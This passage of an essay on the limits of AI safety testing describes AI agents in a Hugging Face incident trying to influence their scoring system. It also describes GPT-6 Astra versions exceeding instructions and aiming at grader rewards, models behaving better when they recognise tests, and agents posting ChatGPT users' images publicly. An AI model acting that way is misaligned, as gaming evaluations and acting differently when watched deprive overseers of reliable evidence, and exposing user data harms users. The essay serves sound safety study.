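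OpenAI found the problem before release because it tested the new version rather than relying on results from the old one. This is the clearest recent case of testing finding a problem that forecasting could not. It was an easy case in some respects, because the testers knew what kinds of behaviour to look for, controlled the model, and could stop the launch. At Hugging Face the harm happened during a test, so testing before release came too late to prevent it.

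Finding a fault is also easier than predicting whether a repair will work. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use further training to reward the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, still finds that it exceeds its instructions and aims at whatever an AI grader is likely to reward. He relies mostly on users' reports and his own impressions, which are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. If he is right, OpenAI found the more serious version of the problem in testing but did not fully fix it.

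### Models that recognise tests

Tests are a good guide to later behaviour only if a model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Shown one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored about 92%. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

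Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to avoid hidden rule-breaking. In tests, one model's rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers found that the models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Experiments that varied how often the reasoning mentioned this suggested that the awareness was part of the cause. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

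Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, except in tests that it recognises, where it behaves perfectly. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If the next version recognises 98% of tests but is otherwise identical, they will measure 0.02%. The model will seem ten times safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. A self-improving system that kept only the changes with good test scores could become better at recognising tests without any plan to deceive, because recognising more tests would raise its score.

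AI systems that recognise a test don't always behave well in it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were plainly acting on the fact that they were being scored, since they were trying to influence the scoring system, yet they behaved far worse than their designers wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests whether or not it recognised them as tests. A bad result is therefore still good evidence of a problem, although a good result is now weaker evidence that there is none.

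Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work. They can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a possible test, though that reasoning may leave out things that affect the model's answer. Otherwise, they can monitor models in real use, where there is no test to detect, but monitoring finds many failures only after they happen. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had already posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites.
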